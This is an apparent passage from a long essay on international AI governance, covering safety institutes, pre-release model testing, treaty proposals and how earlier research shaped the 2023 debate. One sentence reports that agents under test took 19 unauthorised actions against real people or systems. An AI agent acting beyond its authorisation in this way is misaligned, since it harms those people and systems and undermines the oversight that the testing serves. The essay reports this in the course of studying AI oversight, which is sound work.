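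No Western government appears to have introduced a formal licence for frontier models. China came closer in August 2023, when it began to require security assessments and registration for many public chatbots, mainly to control their output. The White House has acted informally. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials deciding which companies could use the newest models and asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. Such informal pressure gives a government much of the power of a licence, but developers have no known standard they can meet to earn permission.

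### From a taskforce to a network

Britain set up the first safety institute in stages. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, who had proposed the guarded island two months earlier, to lead the taskforce. The taskforce was a team of technical experts inside a ministry and had no control over anyone's research. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and at the Bletchley summit in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

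The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in NIST. Several leading companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In November 2024 institutes or similar offices from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco as an international network to share methods and run joint tests.

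The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has tested how well models can carry out cyberattacks and persuade people, among other things. In one comparison, it found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use such a result to estimate how soon a new ability will be available to anyone with enough computers.

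How much testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With ordinary access, they give the model instructions and study its answers. With deeper access, they can examine its internal workings or retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. Testing can also be hazardous. Schwab and colleagues report that, over ten test runs, the British institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or systems.

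### The nearest precursor

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, asked governments to build their own capacity to measure AI. They argued that officials kept being surprised by technologies that had been in development for years, such as facial recognition and deepfakes. Ministers had regular inflation figures to help them manage the economy, but for information on AI they relied on occasional meetings of experts.

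Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products for bias and robustness, track progress on standard benchmarks, count research papers and watch for unusual uses of computing power. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments should set the aims and employ people who understood the technology. They recommended small pilot projects, because a measurement office would be useless if nobody in government listened to it.

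Whittlestone and Clark's proposal resembles the later institutes in many ways. Both have government scientists, tests and early warnings, and neither needs a treaty. The main difference is access to models. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that they expected governments to examine what was commercially available and were not advocating "privileged access to internal IP". The institutes, by contrast, are best known for their work on unreleased models. They also focus much less on bias and research statistics than on weapons and cyberattacks.

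Whittlestone co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which also thanks Clark. The 2021 paper thanks Matt Clifford, an investor who later advised the British prime minister on AI and helped to set up the institute. He had therefore discussed the proposal or commented on a draft two years before he could act on something similar. These links are better evidence of influence than exists for most of the international bodies, although ChatGPT had given the government a much more obvious reason to act.

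Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for the measuring themselves and shape it to suit their interests. The institutes have only partly prevented this, as the UN scientific panel's findings on companies' own tests show.

### Why the first body was national

Almost none of the earlier international designs included a national testing office. This is partly a matter of definition, since people designing an international institution would not usually propose a national office. But many of the designs depended on someone being able to examine an AI system, an ability the new organisation was expected to acquire after governments had founded it.

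Governments found it easier to start by testing models. A minister could set up a taskforce from an existing budget, hire a few dozen specialists and ask companies for access to their models, all without negotiating with another government. Companies had little reason to refuse an office that could not punish them, and a good test result might help their reputation.

A national body also had an advantage in handling secrets. Testers who look inside an unreleased model see valuable commercial information and perhaps instructions for building a weapon. Marta Ziosi and colleagues, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. An international agency would have had to persuade the American government to let foreign officials run these tests.

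The certification scheme of August 2023 came closest to the later arrangement, because it left inspections to national regulators. *Frontier AI Regulation* also predicted that countries such as the United States and Britain would act first and build an international regime later. Neither paper discussed the possibility that the national bodies would begin work before they had any rules to enforce.

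### Access without authority

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The official reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration reversed its request in October.

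Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. A British law requiring companies to share models before selling them in Britain would give the institute a right it now lacks, but an American company whose government objected might delay its British release. The episode therefore supports one argument for an international agreement, since only the American government can promise not to interfere.

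Critics also object that an institute cannot stop a model it finds dangerous. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, all outside the United States and China, almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

There are arguments for separating the two roles. Tests that cannot show a model to be safe are a poor basis for a permanent veto, and companies might share less with an office that could close them down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute, which has no formal powers, with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and other institutes use its testing software, Inspect. But its influence depends on companies wanting to fix what it finds. If a company decided to release a dangerous model anyway, the institute could only warn its own government,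 and Britain has no law written specifically to stop such a release.

Relying on companies' goodwill also carries risks. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that regulators who rely on companies for expertise may come to share the companies' views. In 2026 Clifford accepted a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public research funder. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. Her concern was about ARIA, but the same small group of people moves between the companies and the offices that test their models.

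### New names and narrower missions

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security and not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for cyber and biological risks under voluntary agreements, but it also assesses foreign systems and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

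None of the three names still includes the word "safety". The technical work changed less, since it had covered weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning. The American body's purpose changed more, because it now defends the country's companies against foreign rules, which will make it harder for it to act as a neutral partner in a network.

In late 2026 the British institute is more prominent but less secure than at its founding. In October the government announced new measures against AI risks, including changes to legislation and a better response to incidents (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). On 30 November the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls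 for global action*, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on access to models before their release. It could help private testing companies meet a common standard and do research on verification, where a country that is not an AI superpower might be an impartial mediator. Both roles look useful, though neither would replace early access.

### A treaty that relies on the institutes

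Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 to give the institutes the authority they lack. Their conditional AI safety treaty would let companies develop models above a compute threshold only on certain conditions:

1. The institutes set the threshold and revise it.
2. During training, at intervals the institutes approve, they or other public bodies test the model with access to its inner workings.
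3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management of risk.
4. Cloud companies identify their large customers and report how much compute they use.
5. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government responsible must make the developer pause.

The treaty would ideally cover military models, which the certification scheme left out, as well as civilian ones. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, so a project like MAGIC would face the same tests as a company. An international body might inspect data centres to reduce suspicion between states, but each government would enforce the rules at home.

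This is a more practical starting point than most of the earlier enforcement agencies had, because the testers already exist and have worked together. It also makes the quality of the tests much more important. An institute can now publish an uncertain result, but under this proposal it would have to decide whether the uncertainty justified stopping a project worth billions of dollars. The institutes might disagree, and a government could press its own institute to pass a model from a favoured domestic company. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results, but do not explain who would settle a dispute.

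They also say the treaty would need both China and the United States, but the United States has since rejected global AI structures. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may not sign an agreement until the public and policymakers see the risks differently, perhaps after AI has done visible harm. They therefore recommend starting with mandatory incident reporting, which any country can introduce alone. In September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Onwurah was still asking the British government, in a House of Commons letter, what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether they were adequate.

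## Earlier ideas that the 2023 proposals left out

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require a government to make a developer pause if official testers found an unacceptable risk. Grant Wilson had proposed a similar duty in 2013, but the best-known proposals of 2023 left it out, along with several other ideas from the earlier research.

Some of these ideas are absent from the 2023 texts. Others, such as the Windfall Clause, appeared in research papers that year but made little impression on politicians, companies or the press. Writers also considered regulating military AI together with civilian AI, but gave reasons for not doing so. Later negotiators can learn from those reasons, but they can tell very little about whether an idea was good from the fact that it was neglected.

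### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Wilson proposed one treaty for AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology because he expected the three to merge in many products. He thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate global risk and that AI would pose one later.

The treaty relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments may act against a serious hazard before scientists are certain of it. Existing agreements contain weaker and stronger versions. The UN climate convention says only that uncertainty should not be an excuse for delay. WTO rules on food and plant safety let governments take precautions but do not require any. Wilson preferred the version in the treaty on trade in endangered species, which obliges governments to favour conservation when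 they are unsure. His own treaty would have worked like this:

1. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil-society representatives examines the evidence about a technology.
2. If the experts find "reasonable grounds for concern" that the risk is unacceptable, all member states must regulate the technology, or ban it until researchers know more.
3. Anyone who wants to continue the work must rebut the finding.
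4. Member states can overturn the experts' decision, but only by a majority or two-thirds vote.

The experts could require fairly cheap measures against the worst case even when nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Wilson's example was a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons. He also wanted international inspections of dangerous laboratories, and either national "science courts" or an international court to hear disputes. Ordinary American federal courts could struggle with such disputes because their judges often admit only testable scientific evidence, and nobody can safely test whether a technology will destroy the world.

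The 2023 review *International AI Institutions* describes the treaty, so scholars knew of it, but it had no visible place in the public debate. Parts of it survived in separate proposals. Rees and his co-authors wanted a panel on technology in general, PauseAI wanted an agency to approve large training runs, and Miotti and Wasil wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. The link between an expert finding and a duty to act did not survive. The scientific panels proposed in 2023 mostly followed the IPCC, which avoids prescribing policy, while the proposed regulators relied on compute thresholds, tests and inspections.

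In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the organisations that might sponsor a treaty and found problems with each. The World Health Organization, for example, had produced only one treaty, and UNESCO usually preferred non-binding texts. They thought a new body might be best, one that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. But they also warned of "treaty fatigue", because some poor countries could not afford to administer more treaties and some rich ones disliked international law or did not want to spend more on it. Overcoming this might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe.

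There were good reasons to leave the treaty aside. A cautious panel could find "reasonable grounds for concern" about almost any new frontier model. A compute threshold is cruder, but a developer can tell in advance whether it applies. Wilson also wanted a majority or two-thirds vote to be enough to change the treaty for every member. The Montreal Protocol allows a two-thirds vote to tighten its limits on chemicals, but companies could replace those chemicals with others. The United States and China have no comparable substitute for frontier AI, and it is hard to imagine either letting other countries vote to restrict it.

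Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty would restore the duty to act in a form governments might find easier to accept. The duty would apply to one model at a time instead of a whole technology, and national institutes would make the finding that triggers it. The UN's scientific panel has no such power.

### A coordinator for international AI law

The first of the three bodies that Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2019 was a "coordinator and catalyser". International rules on AI were already emerging in several places, including the UN's shipping agency, the convention on road traffic and the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and data processing. The coordinator would help these rules fit together, then encourage governments to negotiate treaties on neglected subjects. Kemp and colleagues saw gaps in the rules on surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making.

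Their main precedent was the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which had coordinated environmental agreements and helped to start new ones, such as the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. They also suggested bringing new AI institutions under an umbrella body, as the WTO had done for trade agreements. Following the International Labour Organization, they suggested that other important groups could have voting rights as well as states.

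Like Wilson's treaty, the coordinator received little attention in 2023. *International AI Institutions* lists it, but the calls that made headlines that spring were for an agency with inspectors. This is understandable, since most people were worried about losing control of AI and few about whether shipping rules were consistent with traffic rules. At the end of the year, the UN advisory body's interim report included coordination in its list of functions. Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), two civil-society organisations, wanted the UN to prioritise coordination, scientific research and risk monitoring, because the other functions needed more consensus first.

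UNEP's record is a reason to doubt the proposal. A year after the proposal, three people who had helped write it pointed out in the paper by Cihon and colleagues that environmental bodies do not have to defer to UNEP when their work overlaps. This led to conflicts over jurisdiction and contradictory policies, and the dispute over hydrofluorocarbons went on for decades even though UNEP existed. An AI coordinator without authority could face similar problems, but one with authority would be much harder to create.

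The need for coordination has nevertheless grown with the number of bodies. In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body called the patchwork of norms and institutions "still nascent and full of gaps". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, criticises overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory rules in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), and adds that the outcomes have in some cases marginalised developing countries' priorities.

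The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) came closer to the 2019 idea. It recommended that the first two sessions of the UN dialogue produce six things, including a mechanism to make national regulations compatible and a paper on options for institutional coherence. These are much less than a coordinator, but governments would have to discuss whether they wanted one. The first session did not create a coordinator.

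### Checking existing bodies before building a new one

Cihon and colleagues had warned that a badly designed central body could be brittle and hard to replace. They therefore suggested finding out first how well the existing bodies worked together. Their plan asked three questions, and developments since then suggest some first answers:

| Subject | Question | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
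| Conflict | How far do the bodies' principles and decisions contradict one another over time? | China's new organisation and the ITU may produce rival technical standards |
| Coordination | Are the bodies taking steps to complement one another? | The OECD collects company reports under the G7's code of conduct |
| Catalyst | Are the bodies organising themselves to fill gaps? | None can inspect a frontier AI company without its consent |

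The plan's own methods were more systematic. Researchers would survey experts and officials, and map which organisations' documents cited one another to identify isolated groups. They would also use software to look for contradictions between official statements, meeting minutes and other texts. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN agencies, could review the results regularly. Governments and others could then decide democratically whether to centralise further.

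This plan appears to be absent from the main 2023 proposals, although a 2020 Global Solutions Initiative brief on the G20 had cited the paper in a passage on centralisation. Maas helped to write both the plan and *International AI Institutions*, but the nearest equivalent in the review is a suggestion to use research on past treaties to study how effective each type of institution would be. Such a study could help someone choose a design, but it would not show whether the bodies already working on AI were adequate.

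Timing probably hurt the plan to survey international organisations, because people who thought dangerous systems might be a few years away had little patience for it. The plan also had no agreed sponsor. It did not specify how much conflict or how many gaps would justify a central body, so supporters and opponents of centralisation could have read the same results in opposite ways.

Even so, this is the hardest omission to defend. Monitoring needed no treaty and little money. If it had started when the paper came out in February 2020, there would have been almost three years of results by the release of ChatGPT. People designing institutions in 2023 would then have had more to rely on than a list of existing efforts. Nobody seems to have carried out the full plan since, although today's language models would make it far cheaper to compare the documents. The South Centre and the UN advisory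 body address the right questions in their complaints, but they judge the system as a whole and don't provide the regular measurements that would show whether it was improving.

### A framework convention with a parliament

Robert Whitfield, a former Airbus executive, leads a working group on AI in the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions. The group published a report on the need for global governance of AI in November 2020. In *Engaging with AI Global Governance*, Whitfield compared AI with climate change, where a regime complex had developed around a UN framework convention. He asked where the equivalent for AI was, and wanted it to be centred on a treaty too.

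A framework convention contains general aims and creates the institutions, while more detailed duties follow in separate agreements called protocols. States can therefore join before they have settled every rule. Whitfield's first protocol would have contained enforceable regulations, and three new bodies would have supported the convention:

- an AI Global Authority to carry out inspections, including of military AI
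- an intergovernmental panel to advise on science, technology and policy
- a parliamentary assembly to supervise the system and give it a democratic element

Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a UN parliamentary assembly, notes that such an assembly, if one existed, could have supervised the convention. The plan also included a world conference in 2023, after which governments would appoint a committee to negotiate the treaty.

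Whitfield repeated the call for a convention in June 2023, four days after Guterres had welcomed the idea of an AI agency. In *The Regulation Tortoise and the AI Hare* (2023), published by Inter Press Service, he argued that the UN could include China and Russia, whereas the G7 would be faster but less legitimate. He wanted the system to be fully working within five years because AGI might arrive by then. The convention received little attention in 2023. Whitfield's article left out the parliamentary assembly he had also advocated, which would have been harder still to get governments to accept alongside a treaty. That year, the assembly appeared only in the scholarly review.

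Five years would have been very fast by the standards of climate law. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, even after the climate convention had been agreed. The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent, since the Montreal Protocol came only two years after the Vienna Convention. A framework can lead to action quickly if governments largely agree on what to do next, but they do not have that level of agreement on AI.

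The idea returned in several forms. In May 2024, the Council of Europe's ministers approved a framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Whitfield's working group had been an observer at the talks since January 2023, according to *AI Global Governance*, published by One World Trust, a charity he chairs. Its presence documents a link but does not show that the group changed the text. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, credits the convention with flexible principles that do not depend on a particular technology, but expects exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect.

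The Council of Europe also has what Whitfield wanted for the UN, an assembly of members of national parliaments. In its report on the draft treaty, this Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover companies and public authorities equally, and urged governments to apply all of it to companies when they ratified. Governments remained free to choose whether to do so. An assembly that can only advise can expose a weakness in a treaty, but Whitfield's would have needed some power over the budget or the inspectors to do much more.

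At the UN, the World Federalist Movement asked governments to hold a world conference in 2025 that would lead to negotiations on a convention. The governments created the scientific panel and the annual dialogue instead. One World Trust calls this process "far too slow". There are also smaller proposals for involving parliaments. UNDP's *Empowering parliaments to shape our digital future*, for example, proposes a network through which legislators would share expertise and model laws.

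Villalobos and Maas (2024) examined the convention's prospects in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a year after including Whitfield's version in their review, so the link between the earlier and later work is clear here. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published its own design, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Its convention would cover sharing benefits, reducing global risks and how decisions affecting humanity's future are made. Protocols would address the most urgent matters, including threats to public safety and security.

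In January 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union pointed out in *Global governance of AI*, a briefing for legislators, that the two new UN bodies could not set binding rules, and asked whether states should consider a treaty. UN members do not appear to have begun negotiating one.

### Treating military and civilian AI together

Much of the early work did not sharply separate military from civilian AI. Kemp and colleagues listed human oversight of military systems first among near-term problems, and wanted their expert panel to cover weapons control eventually. Wilson's failsafe was for AI connected to weapons, and Whitfield's authority would have inspected military projects.

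In 2023 Trager and colleagues limited their certification scheme to civilian AI, mainly because companies led the field and arms control was slow. Guterres also supported handling military AI separately, and called for a separate process on norms for it when he addressed the Security Council in July, according to CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. Bremmer and Suleyman, by contrast, included an arms-control arrangement among their three regimes.

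Separating military from civilian AI has since become normal. According to Telecom Live's *UN Resolution on AI Governance*, the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel and dialogue covers only non-military AI. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out defence, which the Council's 1949 statute had placed outside the organisation's work.

Military AI is discussed in separate meetings. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* how talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. That year Guterres also published the first report by a UN Secretary-General on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, a much weaker measure than the inspections Whitfield wanted.

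The argument for separation is that it lets governments agree on something. Cihon and colleagues observed that states with a technological lead had broadly opposed both a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Those states would have had a much stronger reason to oppose the UN panel, or to restrict its access to information, if it had been free to examine their weapons. The United States objected to the panel anyway, but most governments did not.

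Exempting military projects makes a deal easier to sign, but it also makes the civilian limits harder to trust, because it leaves out the projects a rival would fear most. If two rival countries agreed to cap civilian training runs but exempted their armed forces, each would have to consider that the other could train a larger model in a defence laboratory, perhaps with the same chips and some of the same staff.

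Leaving out military AI made sense for scientific reports, product standards and help for poorer countries, which are useful even if armies are exempt. It makes much less sense for a cap on frontier training, because general-purpose models can serve both civilian and military users. There is a precedent for covering both, since chemical weapons inspectors already visit commercial plants and military sites. Letting the UN panel assess published research on military AI would be a far smaller step than sending inspectors into defence laboratories, although the General Assembly would first have to change the panel's mandate.

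## Whether the earlier research informed the 2023 debate

Many of the ideas missing from the 2023 proposals had been in print for years. The people writing in 2023 either had never come across them or knew of them and preferred something else. Nobody can measure directly how well informed a debate is, but some parts of the question have answers: whether the 2023 texts cited the earlier work, whether they dealt with objections and design faults that earlier writers had pointed out, and whether the research reached the people who made decisions.

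### What the 2023 texts cite

The paper by Ho and colleagues has 51 references. Only three are earlier works on how states might control or share advanced AI: Miailhe's 2018 article on an expert panel, the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan. A working paper that Trager wrote with Richard Jordan and Nicholas Emery-Xu might be a fourth, but its entry has no date. The references do not include Kemp and colleagues' proposal for three bodies, Cihon and colleagues' study of centralisation, Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal for an organisation, the Windfall Clause, Stafford and Trager's paper on the nuclear bargain, or any of the proposals for an enforcement agency made between 2018 and 2021.

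Trager and colleagues have a much longer bibliography of 140 entries, but none appears to be an earlier design for an international AI body. Three deal with AI and relations between states: the 2022 model of risky technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a study by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of how EU rules affect AI abroad, and Toby Ord's lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. OpenAI's post has no references, only a link explaining what the IAEA is.

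| Text | References | Earlier designs for international AI bodies | Other earlier work on AI and relations between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| Trager and colleagues | 140 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deciding which papers to count in the last column requires some judgement. Counting two more from the certification scheme's bibliography, one on cooperation between AI developers and one on verifying their claims, would raise the scheme's total to five, still less than 4% of its bibliography.

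Ho and colleagues cite recent calls for action much more than earlier research. Of the 13 sources they give as examples of people proposing or discussing an international AI institution or joint project, 11 date from 2023. They describe their paper as a contribution to "these early conversations", although Wilson had published his treaty ten years earlier.

A missing citation is weak evidence that an author did not know a text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, co-wrote both the 2019 submission by Kemp and colleagues and the certification scheme, which does not cite it. The count still shows that a reader who started from these papers would have had trouble finding the earlier designs.

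### Objections that were already in print

All the warnings in the next table had appeared by 2020. The other columns show how three of the 2023 texts responded.

| Earlier warning | Ho and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups of states agree slowly | Start with smaller groups if a risk is urgent | Start with a few states if necessary | Not discussed |
| States will not hand over authority or secrets | Protect secrets during inspections | Leave inspections to national regulators | Begin with voluntary steps by companies, then national rules |
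| Advanced AI is easy to copy | Restrict membership and secure the models | Keep technical details with national regulators | Let the agency set levels of security |
| A badly designed central body is hard to replace | Not discussed | Revise the standards regularly | Not discussed |

The two papers deal with most of the warnings, and OpenAI's short post deals with fewer. The proposals respond least well to the warning in the last row. Cihon and colleagues had suggested expiry dates and regular renegotiation, which would let states reform or close an organisation that had turned out badly. Revising the organisation's standards would keep its rules up to date but would not help if the organisation itself were the problem. Ho and colleagues also did not discuss why the French and Canadian panel had failed in 2019, though they proposed a similar one.

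Where the 2023 papers did respond to a known difficulty, their authors may have learned of it from outside the AI literature. Several of them are scholars of international organisations. Allison Carnegie, a co-author of both papers, had studied with Austin Carson how the IAEA handles secret intelligence. The agency made staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited access to a few of them, and punished leaks. Carnegie and Carson argued in 2019 that states shared more intelligence as a result. Trager and colleagues used this work to suggest how an AI organisation might handle technical secrets. Ho and colleagues likewise cite a 1999 book on the politics of verification and a 2004 article on the IPCC.

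Research therefore informed these papers, but much of it was on older institutions. This older work was probably a better guide to negotiation and inspection than most of the early AI proposals, which tended to be vague about both. However, it did not cover what had already gone wrong with AI bodies.

### Links through people

Most of the ideas that collaborators exchange don't appear in citations. The table lists the people who connect the earlier research most directly with the 2023 texts.

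| Person | Earlier work | Part in the 2023 debate |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Co-wrote the 2019 submission by Kemp and colleagues | Worked on governance at OpenAI, then joined the British taskforce |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Co-wrote the same submission | Co-wrote the certification scheme |
| Allan Dafoe | Co-wrote the Windfall Clause report and the Baruch Plan study | Co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues |
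| Robert Trager | Modelled AI races and the nuclear bargain | Co-wrote the same paper and led the certification scheme |
| Miles Brundage | Led the 2020 report on verifying developers' claims | Co-wrote the same paper and advised on OpenAI's post |
| Duncan Snidal | Studied the soft law on which Erdélyi and Goldsmith relied | Co-wrote the same paper |

These people also met at seminars. Ho and colleagues presented early work at two, in September 2022 and June 2023, so the project began before ChatGPT's release and continued through the press coverage of spring 2023. They also thank Oliver Guest, who proposed his own inspection agency in 2023, and Stewart Patrick, who later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's forecast of a regime complex.

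In a talk at Oxford in January, *A Qualitative Analysis of International Governance Approaches to Powerful Technologies*, Trager and Morris (2023) compared several of the options that politicians would soon be discussing and found that none was best in every respect. They found a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral approach to powerful military technologies, which combined non-proliferation with norms on how states use them, and they thought it might not be enough by itself. Restrictions that depend on verification would cover more risks, but Trager and Morris knew of no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. An international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

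Altman had some contact with the same circle. A February 2022 listing from GovAI, the research centre that Leung helped to found, describes a seminar in which Altman and the economist William Gale discussed how to tax the gains from advanced AI. The seminar was about one of Altman's own blog posts, so it shows that he knew these researchers but not that he took the idea of an inspectorate from them.

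### Leung and the British taskforce

Leung's career is the best-documented link between the early literature and both a company and a government. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she was the centre's head of research and partnerships before becoming governance lead at OpenAI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in October that she was joining it, and noted that her work at OpenAI had included international governance. At the end of the announcement, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, recommended her 2019 doctoral thesis.

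The AI Safety Institute made Leung its chief technology officer in 2024, and *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* records her later move to the centre of government. At least one of the people thanked in OpenAI's post therefore knew the earlier proposals well, though none of the three bodies in the 2019 submission was an inspectorate. Leung joined the taskforce in the same month the prime minister announced it would become a permanent institute. She could shape what the institute did, but there is no sign that she brought about the decision to create it.

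Other links to the taskforce are real but looser:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, joined the advisory board by September 2023.
- **Divya Siddarth**, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, came on secondment to work on testing the social effects of models.
- **Heidy Khlaaf**, who worked on the 2020 verification report, led a partner company's research on cybersecurity.
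- **Nitarshan Rajkumar** co-wrote a British policy report that Ho and colleagues cite among the recent calls for international institutions. He joined the science ministry in April 2023, and in June was its only researcher on frontier AI.
- **Rumman Chowdhury**, another of Ho's co-authors, did not stay. Hogarth announced her as a research director in October, but the AI Safety Institute reported a few months later that they would find other ways to work together.

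The British government was mainly looking for technical skill. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured its progress by its staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 in October. Knowledge of treaties or international organisations did not count towards the total. This focus made sense for a team that had to test models, but it meant the government was mostly not hiring the researchers who had spent years designing international bodies.

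People also moved from government to research. Henry de Zoete led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and the founding of the institute. After leaving Downing Street in 2024, he joined the research group that Trager directs, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete*. His move came too late to influence the 2023 proposals, though such moves may make later ones more realistic.

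### The United Nations

Kemp and colleagues submitted their 2019 proposal directly to the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which received 108 submissions and chose six groups, including theirs, to present at an online meeting. The UN proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, but Guterres did not launch it until October 2023. The panel knew of the proposal, so obscurity cannot fully explain why so little happened for three years.

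No one in the table above appears to have led the research for the new UN AI Advisory Body. According to UNU-CPR, the policy research centre of the UN's university, that job went to Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist at the university. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, a press release on the body's final report, says the consultations included more than 250 written submissions, 18 detailed discussions of particular subjects and over 2,000 participants. The final report discusses whether to create an international AI agency. With so many contributors, and with the IAEA so widely discussed in the press, nobody could say whose argument led the body to include that question.

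Later contacts are easier to trace. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Trager argued that developers and owners of large computing facilities should report to an international system, which could reveal attempts to escape one country's rules by splitting a training run between several (Oxford Martin School, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). A year later, Morse, Trager and Lall advised on the UN's scientific panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and revised their advice to reflect the negotiators' draft. Trager and Ranjit Lall had both worked on the certification scheme. Few of the early proposals had been able to comment on a specific negotiating text.

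### Insiders and outsiders

If the earlier research made a difference, proposals by people close to it should be better in some way than those by other people. Trager and colleagues saw room for improvement, writing that even those calling for international governance seemed to have "only nascent ideas" about what would be feasible.

The Elders, who are experienced diplomats and politicians, did not specify in their May 2023 statement which AI projects their proposed agency would inspect or how inspectors would recognise a dangerous one. Altman and his colleagues at least offered a threshold in OpenAI's post, which was just as brief and was published nine days earlier. They thought that tracking computing power and energy might make enforcement possible, and they raised the possibility of limiting how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year.

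The Elders handled diplomacy better than OpenAI did. They proposed a route to a treaty, whereas OpenAI left open who would found the agency. Their request for benefit sharing would also give poorer countries a reason to support the agency. Mary Robinson and her colleagues would have known without reading AI governance research that most governments would want something in return for their support.

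Two short statements are a very small sample, and OpenAI's technical staff could have thought of tracking compute without governance research. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also unclear, because Reuel and Hogarth both wrote for the press as outsiders in April and were insiders by August.

The difference is clearest in the insiders' longer papers, which explain why a state might refuse to join, what it might try to hide and which existing organisation had faced the same problem. None of this was needed to win attention. Ho and colleagues cite The Elders, Hogarth, and Marcus and Reuel, so the researchers were responding to public proposals at least as much as they were supplying ideas for them.

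### Whether research made the debate too nuclear

The early literature on AI governance as a whole drew on models from environmental law, labour relations, trade, banking and physics. Someone who had read all of it in early 2023 would have known of plenty of alternatives to the IAEA. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" nevertheless often suspect that this research had narrowed the debate to nuclear comparisons.

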